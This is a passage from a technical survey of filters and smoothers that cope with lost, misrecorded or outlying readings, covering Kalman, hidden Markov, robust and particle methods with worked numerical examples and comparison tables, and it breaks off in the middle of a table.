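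A filter with a constant gain handles lost readings less well than the optimal filter, which adjusts its gain after every loss. Sinopoli and colleagues consider a case with growth factor 1.25, process variance 1 and measurement variance 2.5. The gain that suits a loss-free channel keeps the expected error bounded only if at least 45% of readings arrive. A constant gain designed for a 60% arrival rate gives an expected squared prediction error of 7.3 at that rate, but about 85 if the rate falls to 40%. The optimal filter's error stays below 40 at the lower rate.

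The filter can often track the state even when its expected error covariance is unbounded, because rare, long gaps between readings make the average diverge. With a growth factor of 1.25 and an arrival rate of 0.3, a reading has arrived within the last two steps about half the time, and the estimate is then reasonable. *Kalman filtering with intermittent observations: Weak convergence to a stationary distribution* (2012) proves that the error covariance settles into a stationary distribution even below the critical rate.

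With several state components, the same formula, with the largest eigenvalue of $F$ in place of $a$, gives only a lower bound on the critical rate. The bound is exact if $H$ is invertible or if $F$ has a single unstable eigenvalue, but otherwise it can be far too optimistic. *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* (Park and Sahai, 2013) gives an example in which one component is multiplied by 2 at each step, the other by −2, and the sensor reads their sum. Readings at even times determine the sum of the two starting values, and readings at odd times determine their difference, so the filter needs both. All the odd-time readings in $2k$ steps go missing with probability $p^k$, where $p$ is the loss rate, while the variance grows by a factor of $16^k$. The loss rate must therefore be below 1/16, although the simple formula would allow 1/4. Park and Sahai prove that taking readings at slightly random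 times breaks this odd-even pattern and almost surely makes the simple formula correct.

*Remote State Estimation over Unreliable Channels with Unreliable Feedback* (2025) reviews work that found that a sensor able to compute gives the receiver the most information by transmitting its own best estimate of the state instead of the raw reading. Each estimate that arrives then makes up for all the earlier losses.

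Real channels often fail in bursts. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2014), in *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels*, study a channel that switches from working to failed with probability $p$ and from failed to working with probability $q$ at each step. If one noise-free reading would determine the whole state, the expected error stays bounded exactly when

$$a^2(1-q) < 1,$$

where $a$ is again the largest eigenvalue. The failure rate $p$ does not enter. With a growth factor of 1.25, a channel that fails one step in a hundred and recovers with probability 0.3 delivers 97% of readings, yet the expected error is unbounded. Independent losses at an arrival rate of 37% would keep it bounded. When a state needs several readings to determine it, the failure rate matters too, and Wu and colleagues prove that each recovery rate has its own critical failure rate.

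### Misrecorded symbols

For misrecorded symbols, let $c_{kl}$ be the probability that the record shows symbol $l$ when the true symbol was $k$. Summing over the true symbol gives the effective emission table,

$$\tilde b_i(l) = \sum_k b_i(k)\, c_{kl}.$$

The received sequence is an ordinary hidden Markov model with this table, so filtering, smoothing and decoding need no other change.

Some recording processes have known error rates by design. *Lambda-randomization* (2026) describes randomized response, a survey technique in which respondents protect their privacy by randomizing their true answers according to a published table of error probabilities. In other cases an analyst estimates the table. The documentation of msmbayes, a software package for models of movement between states such as stages of disease, gives a fitted example in which a patient in state 2 is recorded as being in state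 1 with probability 0.23, and a patient in state 1 is recorded as being in state 2 with probability 0.014. Because each record in this example is a direct but fallible report of the hidden state, the error table is also the emission table.

The effect on influence is large. In the three-state model that Caballero and colleagues attacked, symbol 1 favours state 1 over state 2 by 699 to 1. Suppose that 5% of records show a symbol drawn uniformly from the six. The symbol's probabilities in the two states become

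$$0.95 \times 0.699 + \tfrac{0.05}{6} = 0.672, \qquad 0.95 \times 0.001 + \tfrac{0.05}{6} = 0.0093,$$

and the ratio falls to about 72 to 1. No symbol can now favour one state over another by more than 115 to 1, whatever the original table was, because every entry is at least $0.05/6$.

In the single-symbol attack, where a 1 replaced the 6 at time 3, this lowers the smoothed probability of state 1 at that time from 0.82 with the original table to 0.66, and raises that of state 2 from 0.04 to 0.23. The decoded path is again state 2 throughout. When the readings are correct, the probability of state 2 falls only from 0.946 to 0.942.

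Continuous readings are harder to handle. *Optimal recursive estimation with uncertain observation* (Nahi, 1969) considers a sensor whose readings sometimes contain only noise, as when a radar locks on to a false alarm. The probability of this is known, but which readings are affected is not. Each reading leaves two possibilities, so the exact distribution of the state after $t$ readings is a mixture of up to $2^t$ Gaussians. Nahi's recursion avoids the mixture by finding the best estimate that is linear in the readings. If a reading contains the signal with probability $p$, the linear filter behaves as though the measurement noise had an extra variance of $p(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[x_t^2]$. For a random walk that starts at zero, $\mathbb{E}[x_t^2]$ equals $t$, so with $p = 0.95$ the extra variance after 1,000 steps is 47.5. The filter gives less weight to every reading, including the good ones,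 because its gain cannot depend on how plausible a reading is.

### Evidence of uncertain reliability

Sometimes the designer has no error table, only a judgement about one reading. Suppose the valve's log has a smudged entry at time 2, and an operator is 80% sure it says "open". This judgement could mean two different things, and *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (Munk, Mead and Wood, 2022) compares the rules that follow from each meaning.

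Pearl's virtual evidence (1988) adds a node whose only parent is the uncertain reading. The judgement then means that the smudge is four times as likely if the entry was "open" as if it was "shut". Each state's emission factor becomes a weighted sum, $\sum_k \lambda_k b_i(k)$, with weights 4 and 1. With these weights, the valve is open with probability 0.86. A recording-error table supplies the same kind of evidence, since the received symbol $l$ gives the weights $\lambda_k = c_{kl}$.

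Jeffrey's rule (1965) takes the 80% as the final probability of the entry, after the operator has considered everything, including what the model predicted. It averages the two possible posteriors with those weights:

$$P(x) = \sum_k q(k)\, P(x \mid y = k).$$

The answer is 0.82. The model already gave "open" a probability of 0.64, and virtual evidence would count that probability twice if the operator had used it.

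Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence can give very different posteriors. In one Gaussian example from Munk and colleagues, the state has prior mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the sensor noise has standard deviation 0.3, and the uncertain reading is 2 with standard deviation 1. The posterior mean is 1.92 under Jeffrey's rule and 1.48 under virtual evidence. With a much wider prior, the two posteriors almost coincide. Munk and colleagues recommend Jeffrey's rule when the evidence is a distribution over the reading, and virtual evidence when it is a likelihood. Jeffrey's rule can conflict with the model, for instance when the stated uncertainty about a reading is always larger than the variance the model predicts for it. Virtual evidence always fits into a larger joint model.

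Speech recognition put similar ideas to work in the 1990s and early 2000s, when most recognisers were hidden Markov models. Background noise often hides some frequencies and leaves others clear. Missing-feature methods mark the hidden components of each sound frame as unreliable and integrate them out of the emission density, which is the rule for lost readings applied to part of a reading. Uncertainty decoding is less drastic. A noise-removal step outputs an estimate $\hat y_t$ of the clean features together with an error covariance $E_t$, and the recogniser uses

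$$\mathcal{N}(\hat y_t;\; \mu_i,\; \Sigma_i + E_t)$$

as the emission density of state $i$. For two states with means 0 and 1 and variance 1, a reading of 100 is no longer decisive: if the recogniser knows that the reading has an error variance of 10,000, the odds change by only 1%. Both methods depend on a correct judgement of which components are unreliable, and by how much.

### Wrong rates and deliberate errors

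The same dependence limits every method in this group. In the three-state model, assuming an error rate of 1% instead of 5% raises the odds carried by symbol 1 from 72 to about 261. *Sensitivity of Hidden Markov Models* derives a bound that explains this sensitivity. The bound accounts for the observation, made in speech recognition and bioinformatics, that inference was usually much more sensitive to errors in the emission probabilities than in the transition probabilities.

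A designer who doesn't know the rates can try to learn about the noise from the data. *State estimations and noise identifications with intermittent corrupted observations* (2026) uses Bayesian variational inference, an approximate method, to estimate the state and identify the noise together from intermittent, corrupted readings.

An adversary can do more damage than a wrong error rate because the false symbols are not random. Under the 5% table, the chance that two particular readings are both falsely recorded as symbol 1 is at most about 1 in 14,000, so the model gives this possibility almost no weight. An attacker can cause both errors deliberately. Changing the second and third of the five readings to symbol 1 gives state 1 a smoothed probability of 0.95 at time 3, even with the effective table.

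*Privacy-Preserving Spectrum Data Obfuscation in Next-Generation Spectrum Coexistence Systems* (2026) uses this weakness to protect privacy. A licensed radio user must disclose something about its state to another user who shares the spectrum, so it announces a set of possible states that includes the true one. The other user runs a hidden Markov filter that assumes the set was chosen at random from all sets that include the true state. The licensed user instead chooses the set by a structured rule, so the filter's emission probabilities don't match its readings.

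## Filters that limit the influence of one reading

A filter can limit the effect of any single reading on the estimate even if its designer does not know how often readings go wrong or what the false values look like. The Kalman filter's correction $K_t e_t$ grows in proportion to the innovation, so the filters below replace it with one that stays bounded however large $e_t$ becomes. *Optimally Robust Kalman Filtering* (Ruckdeschel, 2010) uses boundedness as the test of robustness, because with an unbounded correction even a tiny rate of contamination can make the expected squared error arbitrarily large. Every linear filter that uses its readings at all fails this test.

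### Clipping the correction

The smallest change to the Kalman filter leaves the prediction step alone and shortens any correction longer than a chosen length $b$:

$$m_t = m_t^- + H_b(K_t e_t), \qquad H_b(z) = z\,\min\{1,\; b/|z|\}.$$

Ruckdeschel (2010), in *Optimally Robust Kalman Filtering at Work*, calls this filter rLS and tests it on the random-walk example. With a clip at 1.5, a reading wrong by 100 shifts the estimate by 1.5 instead of 61.8, assuming the correct reading would have matched its prediction. The next two correct readings reduce the shift to 0.57 and 0.22. The clip limits each reading separately, so ten false readings in a row can move the estimate by 15 units. The covariance recursion is unchanged, so the filter's computed variance is still 0.618 after a reading it has mostly clipped.

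The clip also acts on good readings. In the steady state, the correct corrections in this example have a standard deviation of exactly 1, so a clip at 1.5 shortens 13% of them. This raises the expected squared error of one update by 7%. Ruckdeschel calls such a loss an "insurance premium", and one way to choose $b$ is to fix the premium in advance. The other is to fix the fraction $r$ of readings that may be false and solve

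$$(1-r)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl(|K_te_t| - b\bigr)_+ = r\,b,$$

where the expectation is over clean readings and the subscript plus sets negative values to zero. A clip at 1.5 corresponds to $r = 3.8\%$. For $r = 10\%$ the clip falls to 1.14 and the premium rises to 18%. Ruckdeschel, Spangl and Pupashenko (2012), in *Robust Kalman tracking and smoothing with propagating and non-propagating outliers*, prefer to fix $r$. In some models a new reading adds so little that ignoring it costs only 5%, and a premium of 10% is then impossible to spend.

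The equation for $b$ comes from a minimax theorem. Suppose that, with probability at most $r$, a value drawn from an arbitrary distribution replaces the reading, independently of the state. If the prediction is Gaussian, the clipped filter has the smallest worst-case expected squared error for that update. The least favourable false readings fall only where the Kalman correction $z$ satisfies $|z| > b$, and are just frequent enough that a reading with correction $z$ is genuine with probability $b/|z|$. The best correction is $z$ if the reading is genuine and zero if it is false, because a false reading carries no information about the state. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is $z \cdot b/|z|$, which has size $b$ and the direction of $z$, so clipping is the best response to this distribution. No other distribution gives the clipped filter a larger expected squared error,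 because a false reading can add at most $b^2$ and these always add that much.

In the random-walk example with $r = 3.8\%$, the worst-case error is 0.78. The Kalman filter's error is 0.618 on clean data and has no upper limit on contaminated data. Almost all of the least favourable readings lie between 1.5 and 4 standard deviations from their prediction, so they are not gross errors. The theorem does not cover an opponent who can see the state, and it holds exactly for only one update, because the prediction error is no longer Gaussian after a clipped correction. Ruckdeschel gets a minimax result for later steps only by allowing contamination of the state's distribution too.

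### Score functions and M-estimation

An older approach starts from the distribution of the noise. Masreliez proved in 1975 that if the predicted state is Gaussian and the noise has any known density, the conditional mean and covariance of the state are

$$m_t = m_t^- + P_t^- H^\top \Psi(e_t), \qquad P_t = P_t^- - P_t^- H^\top\, \Psi'(e_t)\, H P_t^-.$$

Here $\Psi$ is the score function, the negative derivative of the log-density of the innovation. With Gaussian noise, $\Psi(e) = S_t^{-1}e$ and the filter is the Kalman filter. If 10% of the random walk's readings have noise variance 100 instead of 1, an innovation of 100 almost certainly comes from the noisy group, and the correction is only 1.6. An innovation of 1,000 still gives a correction of 16, so a mixture of Gaussians reduces the influence of an extreme reading but does not bound it.

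The noise density is rarely known, so Martin (1979) replaced the score with a function chosen for its shape. The resulting filters are called approximate conditional-mean (ACM) filters, and *Robust Filtering for Linear State-space Models with Non-propagating Outliers* (Spangl, 2025) extends them to readings with several components. The function is usually Hampel's, applied to the standardised innovation $s = e_t/\sqrt{S_t}$. It equals $s$ up to $a$, stays at $a$ until $s$ reaches $b$, falls linearly to zero at $c$, and is zero beyond. With $a = b = 2.5$ and $c = 5$, the correction in the random-walk example peaks at 2.5 for an innovation of 4.0 and is zero for innovations above 8.1, so a reading wrong by 100 has no effect. The filter is most vulnerable to moderately wrong readings, which Ruckdeschel points out are much harder to find by inspecting the data.

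Between the peak and the cut-off, $\Psi'$ is negative, so the reported variance rises from 1.618 before the reading to 2.618 after it, as it should when a reading is suspicious but not absurd. With several components, the jumps in $\Psi'$ cause numerical trouble, and Spangl found that they could produce asymmetric covariance matrices. Spangl's alternative filter replaces the derivative with the continuous weight $\psi(s)/s$, where $\psi$ is Hampel's function.

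M-estimation arrives at similar updates by treating the Kalman update as a least-squares problem. With one component and noise variance 1, the new estimate minimises

$$\frac{(x - m_t^-)^2}{2P_t^-} + \rho_k(y_t - x).$$

The Kalman filter uses $\rho(r) = r^2/2$. Huber's loss $\rho_k$ is the same up to $|r| = k$ and grows linearly beyond it, with slope $k$. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the estimate moves at most $P_t^- k$ from the prediction. For this scalar update, this is the same as clipping at $b = P_t^- k$, so $k = 0.93$ reproduces the clip at 1.5 in the random-walk example. The two methods differ when readings have several components, and M-estimation then needs an iterative solver at each step. Minimising the sum of such losses over the whole trajectory gives a robust smoother.

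### Heavy tails and weighted likelihoods

Student-t noise has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, so large errors surprise the model less. One way to generate it is to draw a random precision $\tau$ for each reading from a gamma distribution with shape and rate $\nu/2$, and then give the reading Gaussian noise of variance $R/\tau$. For a scalar residual $r$, the expected precision is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau \mid r] = \frac{\nu+1}{\nu + r^2/R}.$$

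The noise model implies a weight $\tau$ for each reading. A typical filter updates the state with noise variance $R/\tau$, recomputes $\tau$ from the new residual, and repeats. With $\nu = 4$, a reading that is wrong by 100 in a random-walk model has a weight of 0.0005 and shifts the estimate by about 0.08. Ruckdeschel classes these filters as highly robust, but warns that they may be too pessimistic when most of the data are nearly Gaussian.

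Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, remove the iteration. Generalised Bayesian inference replaces the log-likelihood in Bayes' rule with another loss, and here the loss is the Gaussian log-likelihood multiplied by a weight $W^2$ that depends on the innovation. The update is then the ordinary Kalman update with $R$ replaced by $R/W^2$. A smooth choice of weight is the inverse multiquadric,

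$$W^2 = \Bigl(1 + \frac{e_t^2}{c^2}\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

With scale $c = 2$ in the random-walk example, an innovation of 100 gives $W^2 = 1/2501$. The noise variance becomes 2,501, the gain falls to 0.00065, and the estimate shifts by 0.065. The reported variance is 1.617, almost the same as without the reading. In this example, $W^2$ is proportional to the Student-t weight with $\nu = c^2$. Duran-Martin and colleagues derive the version that scales the innovation by the sensor noise. They start from a gamma prior on $\tau$, take the most probable value of $\tau$, and ignore the uncertainty in the prediction. They also test a hard threshold, which sets the weight to 1 or 0.

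### The posterior influence function

To measure a reading's effect on the variance as well as the mean, Duran-Martin and colleagues use the posterior influence function,

$$\mathrm{PIF}(y_t^c) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(x_t \mid y_t^c, y_{1:t-1}) \,\big\|\, p(x_t \mid y_t, y_{1:t-1})\bigr),$$

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior with a corrupted reading $y_t^c$ and the posterior with the clean one. They call a filter outlier-robust if this has a finite upper limit over all $y_t^c$. For the Kalman filter the function grows with the square of the error, and in the random-walk example a reading wrong by 100 gives a value of 3,090.

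They prove that the weighted filter is outlier-robust if $W$ and $W^2\|y_t\|$ are both bounded. For a scalar state, let the clean posterior have mean $m$ and variance $V$, and the corrupted one $m_c$ and $V_c$. The influence is then

$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{V_c}{V} - 1 - \ln\frac{V_c}{V} + \frac{(m_c - m)^2}{V}\right).$$

The corrupted variance $V_c$ is at most the predicted variance, which does not depend on the new reading, and at least the variance that the largest possible weight would give. The ratio $V_c/V$ therefore stays between two positive constants, so the logarithm's contribution to the total is bounded. The corrupted mean differs from the prediction by $V_c H W^2 e_t/R$. This difference is bounded because $V_c$ is bounded and so is $W^2|e_t|$, since the prediction is fixed and $W^2|y_t|$ is bounded. All the terms are therefore bounded, and the proof for vectors follows the same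 steps with traces and determinants. The Kalman filter violates the condition on $W^2\|y_t\|$ because it has $W = 1$, which leaves this quantity unbounded.

If the correct random-walk reading matches its prediction, a reading wrong by 100 has an influence of 0.33 on the inverse-multiquadric filter, nearly all of it from the wider variance. No reading has an influence above 0.93. The theorem covers one false reading at the current time, with the earlier readings held fixed, and assumes known noise covariances. *Robust Ensemble Kalman Filtering Under Observation Noise Misspecification* (2026) proves a related bound for a filter that represents the state by a set of samples, where the contamination can follow any probability distribution. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* shows that bounded weights alone do not protect a model that also infers a discrete regime.

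A strict limit on influence tends to cost more on clean data. The table gives figures for one update of the random walk from its steady state, with shifts measured from a correct reading that matches its prediction:

| Filter | Shift from a reading wrong by 100 | Largest shift from any reading | Extra squared error on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman | 61.8 | no limit | 0% |
| Clip at 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7% |
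| Hampel function (2.5, 2.5, 5) | 0 | 2.5 | 2% |
| Inverse multiquadric, $c = 2$ | 0.065 | 1.0 | 27% |
| Inverse multiquadric, $c = 4$ | 0.26 | 2.0 | 5% |

With $c = 2$, the inverse multiquadric loses considerable accuracy on uncorrupted data because it reduces the weight of every reading that differs from its prediction, including ordinary ones. A reading whose innovation is one standard deviation loses 40% of its weight.

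### Bad readings and real jumps

A large innovation can also mean that the state has jumped. An additive outlier is an error in a reading, and an innovative outlier is a jump in the state. A filter should ignore an additive outlier and follow an innovative one, but the two look the same when they first appear.

Suppose the random walk's state jumps by 100 and then stays close to its new value. The Kalman filter's error falls to 38 after one reading and below 1 after five. The filter with a clip at 1.5 needs 66 readings, because it moves only 1.5 per reading. The inverse-multiquadric filter with $c = 2$ also needs more than 60. Hampel's function rejects every reading until the predicted variance has grown enough that an innovation of 100 is less than five standard deviations, which takes almost 400 steps. A hard threshold measured in units of sensor noise stays fixed as the predicted variance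 grows, so the filter may never recover.

Ruckdeschel derives a filter for jumps by exchanging the roles of state and noise. When the sensor reads the whole state, a reading is the sum of a state and an error, so estimating one is equivalent to estimating the other. The Kalman filter's estimate of the error is $(I - HK_t)e_t$, and the jump-following filter clips this instead of the correction:

$$m_t = m_t^- + H^{-1}\bigl[e_t - H_b\bigl((I - HK_t)e_t\bigr)\bigr].$$

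With the same clip of 1.5, this filter's estimate is within 1.5 of the state immediately after the state jumps by 100, but a reading wrong by 100 shifts the estimate by 98.5. Ruckdeschel suggests calling it the "hysteric filter". A corresponding minimax theorem covers this filter when the state is contaminated and the reading errors are assumed clean. If the sensor reads only part of the state, a generalised inverse replaces $H^{-1}$, and some jumps stay hidden. For example, a position sensor cannot reveal a sudden change in velocity until the position has changed, and Ruckdeschel and colleagues note that every filter must fail at the moment the velocity changes.

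Each theorem assumes that only one kind of outlier occurs. To handle both, Ruckdeschel proposes a hybrid filter, which has no minimax guarantee. It runs the two filters in parallel and normally reports the estimates of the one that clips corrections. In that filter, a single bad reading should produce one large innovation, while a jump should produce several in a row. If at least 80% of the last five innovations exceed the 99% quantile expected under the nominal model, the hybrid replaces its last five estimates with those of the jump-following filter and continues from there.

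Ruckdeschel simulated one sequence from the random-walk example, with false readings at times 10, 15 and 23, a trend in the state from time 20 to 25, and a level shift from time 37 to 42. The table gives mean squared errors. The last column leaves out observation 23, the false reading during the trend.

| Filter | Clean | Jumps only | False readings only | Both | Both, without time 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
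| Kalman | 0.59 | 1.04 | 15.25 | 17.00 | 13.28 |
| Clipped correction | 0.75 | 6.54 | 0.91 | 12.89 | 11.58 |
| Jump-following | 0.60 | 0.83 | 30.38 | 30.52 | 24.21 |
| Hybrid | 1.08 | 1.36 | 1.16 | 7.78 | 1.31 |
| ACM | 0.77 | 25.19 | 0.82 | 28.76 | 27.93 |
| Repeated median | 1.41 | 1.36 | 1.79 | 1.53 | 1.56 |

A single sequence is not enough to establish small differences between the filters, but the large ones fit the theory. The hybrid avoids very large errors in both pure cases, but its error on clean data is nearly twice the Kalman filter's. The hybrid failed on the false reading at time 23 because it had just switched to following the state. The repeated-median filter, which uses medians to fit local trends without a state-space model, kept its error below 2 throughout. Ruckdeschel argues that medians become hard to define and slow to compute when readings have many components.

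Liu (2025), in *A Robust State Filter Against Unmodeled Process And Measurement Noise*, extends the weighted-likelihood idea by weighting the process noise as well as the measurement noise. *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering* (2025) extends an earlier clipping filter to handle jumps in the state. Fisch, Eckley and Fearnhead (2020), in *Innovative And Additive Outlier Robust Kalman Filtering With A Robust Particle Filter*, criticize earlier methods that handle outliers in both the state and the readings but return a posterior with a single peak. After a strange reading, the state is probably near either its prediction or the reading, and a single peak cannot represent both possibilities well.

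One filter keeps a set of hypotheses, called particles, about which reading or state change was anomalous and how large the anomaly was. Given one hypothesis, the model is linear and Gaussian, so an ordinary Kalman filter can estimate the state. At each new reading, the algorithm generates from every particle one descendant with no anomaly and several with an anomaly in each possible place. It then keeps a fixed number of descendants, favouring those that explain the data. It uses the new reading to propose anomaly sizes, because sizes drawn without it would rarely be large enough to explain an extreme reading. It can also revisit earlier steps to detect a change of trend that becomes visible only many readings later.

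### Nonlinear models

Clipping and weighting are easy to use in the extended Kalman filter, which replaces a nonlinear model at each step with a linear approximation around the current estimate. The bound on a reading's influence then applies to the approximate posterior and does not limit the error of the approximation.

Particle filters avoid linearisation. Each particle is a possible value of the state. The algorithm moves the particles according to the dynamics, weights each one by the emission density of the new reading, and resamples them in proportion to their weights. An outlier can give almost all the weight to the few particles nearest to it. After resampling, the filter has many copies of a few states, a failure known as degeneracy.

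Calvet, Czellar and Ronchetti (2015), in *Robust Filtering*, call a filter robust if the relative error in the state's distribution is at most a linear function of the size of the perturbation. According to Duran-Martin and colleagues, their method caps the derivative of the log emission density and integrates the result to obtain a new density. Suppose two particles predict readings of 0 and 1, with noise of variance 1. In the ordinary filter, a reading of 100 multiplies the odds of the second particle by $e^{99.5}$. With the derivative capped at 1.5, it multiplies them by at most $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. Calvet and colleagues report that the method also reduces degeneracy.

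Boustati, Damoulas and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Bayesian Filtering via Sequential Monte Carlo*, change the loss instead. They replace the emission density $g(y \mid x)$ in the particle weights with

$$G^\beta(y \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\, g(y \mid x)^\beta - \frac{1}{\beta+1}\int g(y' \mid x)^{\beta+1}\,dy'\right),$$

where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. As $\beta$ goes to zero this becomes the usual likelihood, up to a constant factor. For the same two particles and $\beta = 0.1$, a reading of 100 leaves the odds unchanged, because both densities are practically zero, and no reading can multiply the odds by more than about 5.7.

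The formula also works in a hidden Markov model, with a sum over symbols in place of the integral. In the three-state model that Caballero and colleagues attacked, it reduces the odds that symbol 1 gives in favor of state 1 over state 2 from 699 to about 99. Only the emission factors change, so the recursions stay the same. Boustati and colleagues prove that the particle approximation converges to the modified posterior, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ particles. The evidence that this posterior is closer to the truth comes from experiments.

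In a two-dimensional tracking test, 10% of the readings carried extra noise with a standard deviation of 100. Over a wide range of $\beta$, the new filter's median error was about a tenth of the standard particle filter's and a hundredth of the Kalman filter's. It was also close to the error of a particle filter that used the true noise distribution. In a simulation of an aircraft locating itself over a terrain map, the new filter beat a Student-t particle filter when outliers were rare, but its advantage narrowed as they became more common.

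Boustati and colleagues' third test used readings of fine-particle pollution from one London sensor, with the median of the wider network as the approximate truth. The normalised squared error was 0.144 for Kalman smoothing, 0.116 for a standard particle smoother and 0.061 for the robust version with $\beta = 0.1$. Their 90% intervals contained 69%, 65% and 76% of the values, respectively, so even the robust version was overconfident. They chose the $\beta$ with the lowest median prediction error on past data, which limits the effect of outliers on the choice.

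### Comparisons in simulation

Spangl's 2025 study compares the clipped and ACM filters with the Kalman filter when only the readings are contaminated. Model A has a two-component state that tends to return to zero, and its outliers come from noise of variance 100. Model B contains a random walk, and its outliers add about 25 to one component of the reading and about 30 to the other. Model C tracks a vehicle's position, speed and acceleration in two dimensions over 35 readings, and its outliers have about 3.3 times the usual standard deviation. Spangl simulated 400 sequences at each contamination level. The table gives the median absolute error in the state for three of the five levels. The ACM rows are for the alternative version, with $a = b = 2.5$ and $c = 5$.

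| Model | Filter | 0% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Kalman | 0.97 | 1.08 | 1.23 |
| A | Clipped | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.22 |
| A | ACM | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| B | Kalman | 2.80 | 5.42 | 13.60 |
| B | Clipped | 3.21 | 3.58 | 4.30 |
| B | ACM | 2.81 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| C | Kalman | 2.81 | 3.22 | 3.59 |
| C | Clipped | 3.14 | 3.58 | 4.15 |
| C | ACM | 2.86 | 3.03 | 3.33 |

On clean data the ACM filter's error is at most 2% above the Kalman filter's, while the clipped filter's is 3% to 15% above it. Spangl had set the clipping to give up 10% efficiency. In model C, where the outliers are mild, the clipped filter is worse than the Kalman filter at every level. The designs suit the ACM filter because many of the outliers are far enough out for it to discard and the state never jumps. In Ruckdeschel's simulation, where the state does jump, the same type of filter does badly.

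Duran-Martin and colleagues ran 500 tracking simulations of 1,000 steps each. In one set, the noise had a Student-t distribution with 2.01 degrees of freedom. In the other, 5% of the readings were centred on twice the true position. The weighted filters tracked the object well in both sets and ran as fast as the Kalman filter. A filter that iterates to detect and reject outliers succeeded only in the second set, where it took 3.7 times as long. A filter that re-estimates the noise covariance failed in both. The hard threshold occasionally made large errors in the second set. Duran-Martin and colleagues chose each filter's settings to minimise its error against the true state in the first simulation, which favoured all the robust methods because a user in the field does not know the true state.

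The weighted filters were also used to train small neural networks one example at a time, with the network's parameters as the hidden state. In these tests, 10% of the target values were replaced with random numbers between −50 and 50, and only the weighted filters were both faster and more accurate than online gradient descent. In a simulated atmosphere with 100 variables, where each reading had a 0.1% chance of being replaced by 100, the best weighted filter matched a filter based on Huber's loss. The weighted filters were less sensitive to the choice of threshold, because a clipped outlier still moves the estimate under Huber's loss.

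## Smoothers that resist outliers

In the linear Gaussian model the smoothed means are also the most probable path, so smoothing amounts to a single optimisation problem. It looks for the trajectory $x_1, \dots, x_T$ that minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl\|R^{-1/2}(y_t - Hx_t)\bigr\|^2 + \sum_{t=2}^{T} \bigl\|Q^{-1/2}(x_t - Fx_{t-1})\bigr\|^2,$$

plus a term for the starting state. The first sum penalises a trajectory for missing the readings, and the second penalises it for moving in ways the dynamics make unlikely. Aravkin, Burke and colleagues (2016), in *Generalized Kalman Smoothing*, survey the methods that follow from changing these penalties.

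### The squared penalty

In the random-walk example, setting the derivatives to zero gives, away from the ends of the sequence,

$$-x_{t-1} + 3x_t - x_{t+1} = y_t.$$

Each equation involves only a state and its two neighbours. When the state is a vector, the coefficients are matrix blocks and the system is called block-tridiagonal. We can solve it by eliminating the unknowns from first to last and then substituting back from last to first. The survey shows that the Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother is exactly this procedure. For a state with $n$ components, the number of operations grows as $n^3T$, compared with $n^3T^3$ for a general system of the same size.

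The solution gives a reading the weight $0.447 \times 0.382^{|s|}$ in the estimate $s$ steps away. The filter gives a reading weight 0.618 in the estimate for its own time. One later reading lowers that weight to 0.472 and a second lowers it to 0.451, but it never falls below 0.447, however many readings follow. Neighbouring readings reduce the effect of a bad reading, but that effect is still proportional to the reading's error.

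### Changing the penalty on readings

The squares come from Gaussian noise. If the noise density is proportional to $e^{-\rho(r)}$, the most probable trajectory minimises the sum of $\rho(r_t)$ over the residuals $r_t = y_t - x_t$, plus the penalty on steps. The derivative of $\rho$ is the force with which a reading pulls the trajectory towards itself. With a squared penalty the pull grows with the residual. With an absolute penalty, $\rho(r) = |r|$, it has the same strength at any distance. Huber's penalty, familiar from M-estimation, caps the pull at $k$, and Vapnik's gives none at all inside a dead zone and a constant pull outside it. The Student-t penalty

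$$\rho(r) = \frac{\nu}{2}\ln\Bigl(1 + \frac{r^2}{\nu}\Bigr)$$

gives a pull that rises to a peak at $r = \sqrt\nu$ and then fades towards zero.

The table shows what each does in a long random-walk sequence where every reading except one is 0. The steps keep their squared penalty.

| Penalty on readings | Convex | Shift from a reading of 100 | Largest shift from any reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, $r^2/2$ | yes | 44.7 | no limit |
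| Huber, $k = 1.5$ | yes | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Absolute | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Student-t, $\nu = 4$ | no | 0.03 | 0.8 |

The largest shift under Huber's penalty is $0.809k$, half the largest shift in the corresponding filter, because good readings on both sides constrain the trajectory. The absolute penalty keeps the neighbouring estimates at exactly 0, but it tends to fit some readings perfectly, which is a drawback when every reading contains some noise.

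No convex penalty can behave like the one in the last row, because the slope of a convex function never decreases, so the pull of a distant reading can at best stay constant. A convex penalty corresponds to a noise density whose tails fall at least exponentially, which makes a very large error far less likely than a large one. Under the Cauchy distribution (the Student-t with $\nu = 1$), by contrast, an error known to exceed some large value has about an even chance of exceeding twice that value.

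Convexity matters because every local minimum of a convex problem is also a global minimum. If the readings alternate between 0 and 100, the Student-t objective has one minimum with the trajectory near 0 and an equally good one near 100, and the algorithm's starting point determines which it finds.

### Computing the trajectory

The new penalties have no closed-form solution, but with a suitable algorithm each iteration solves a block-tridiagonal system, so computation per iteration is still linear in $T$. Aravkin (2011), in *A statistical and computational theory for robust and sparse Kalman smoothing*, showed this for interior-point methods, which are related to Newton's method, with all the convex penalties above. The number of iterations depends heavily on the algorithm. On a test problem with an absolute penalty, the survey's interior-point method took 27 iterations. A method that factorises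 the system once and reuses the result does less computation per iteration but took 300, and a variant that avoids solving systems altogether took about 50,000.

For the Student-t penalty, *Robust and Trend Following Student's t Kalman Smoothers* (Aravkin, Burke and Pillonetto, 2013) replaces the objective at each iteration with a convex approximation that gives large residuals little weight. It proves that, under conditions on the model, the iterations approach a stationary point, which may not be the best trajectory.

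In their main test, they reconstruct a smooth curve from 100 readings. The noise variance is 0.25, except in some readings that have much larger errors. The table gives the median squared error over 1,000 runs.

| Outliers | Squared | Absolute | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
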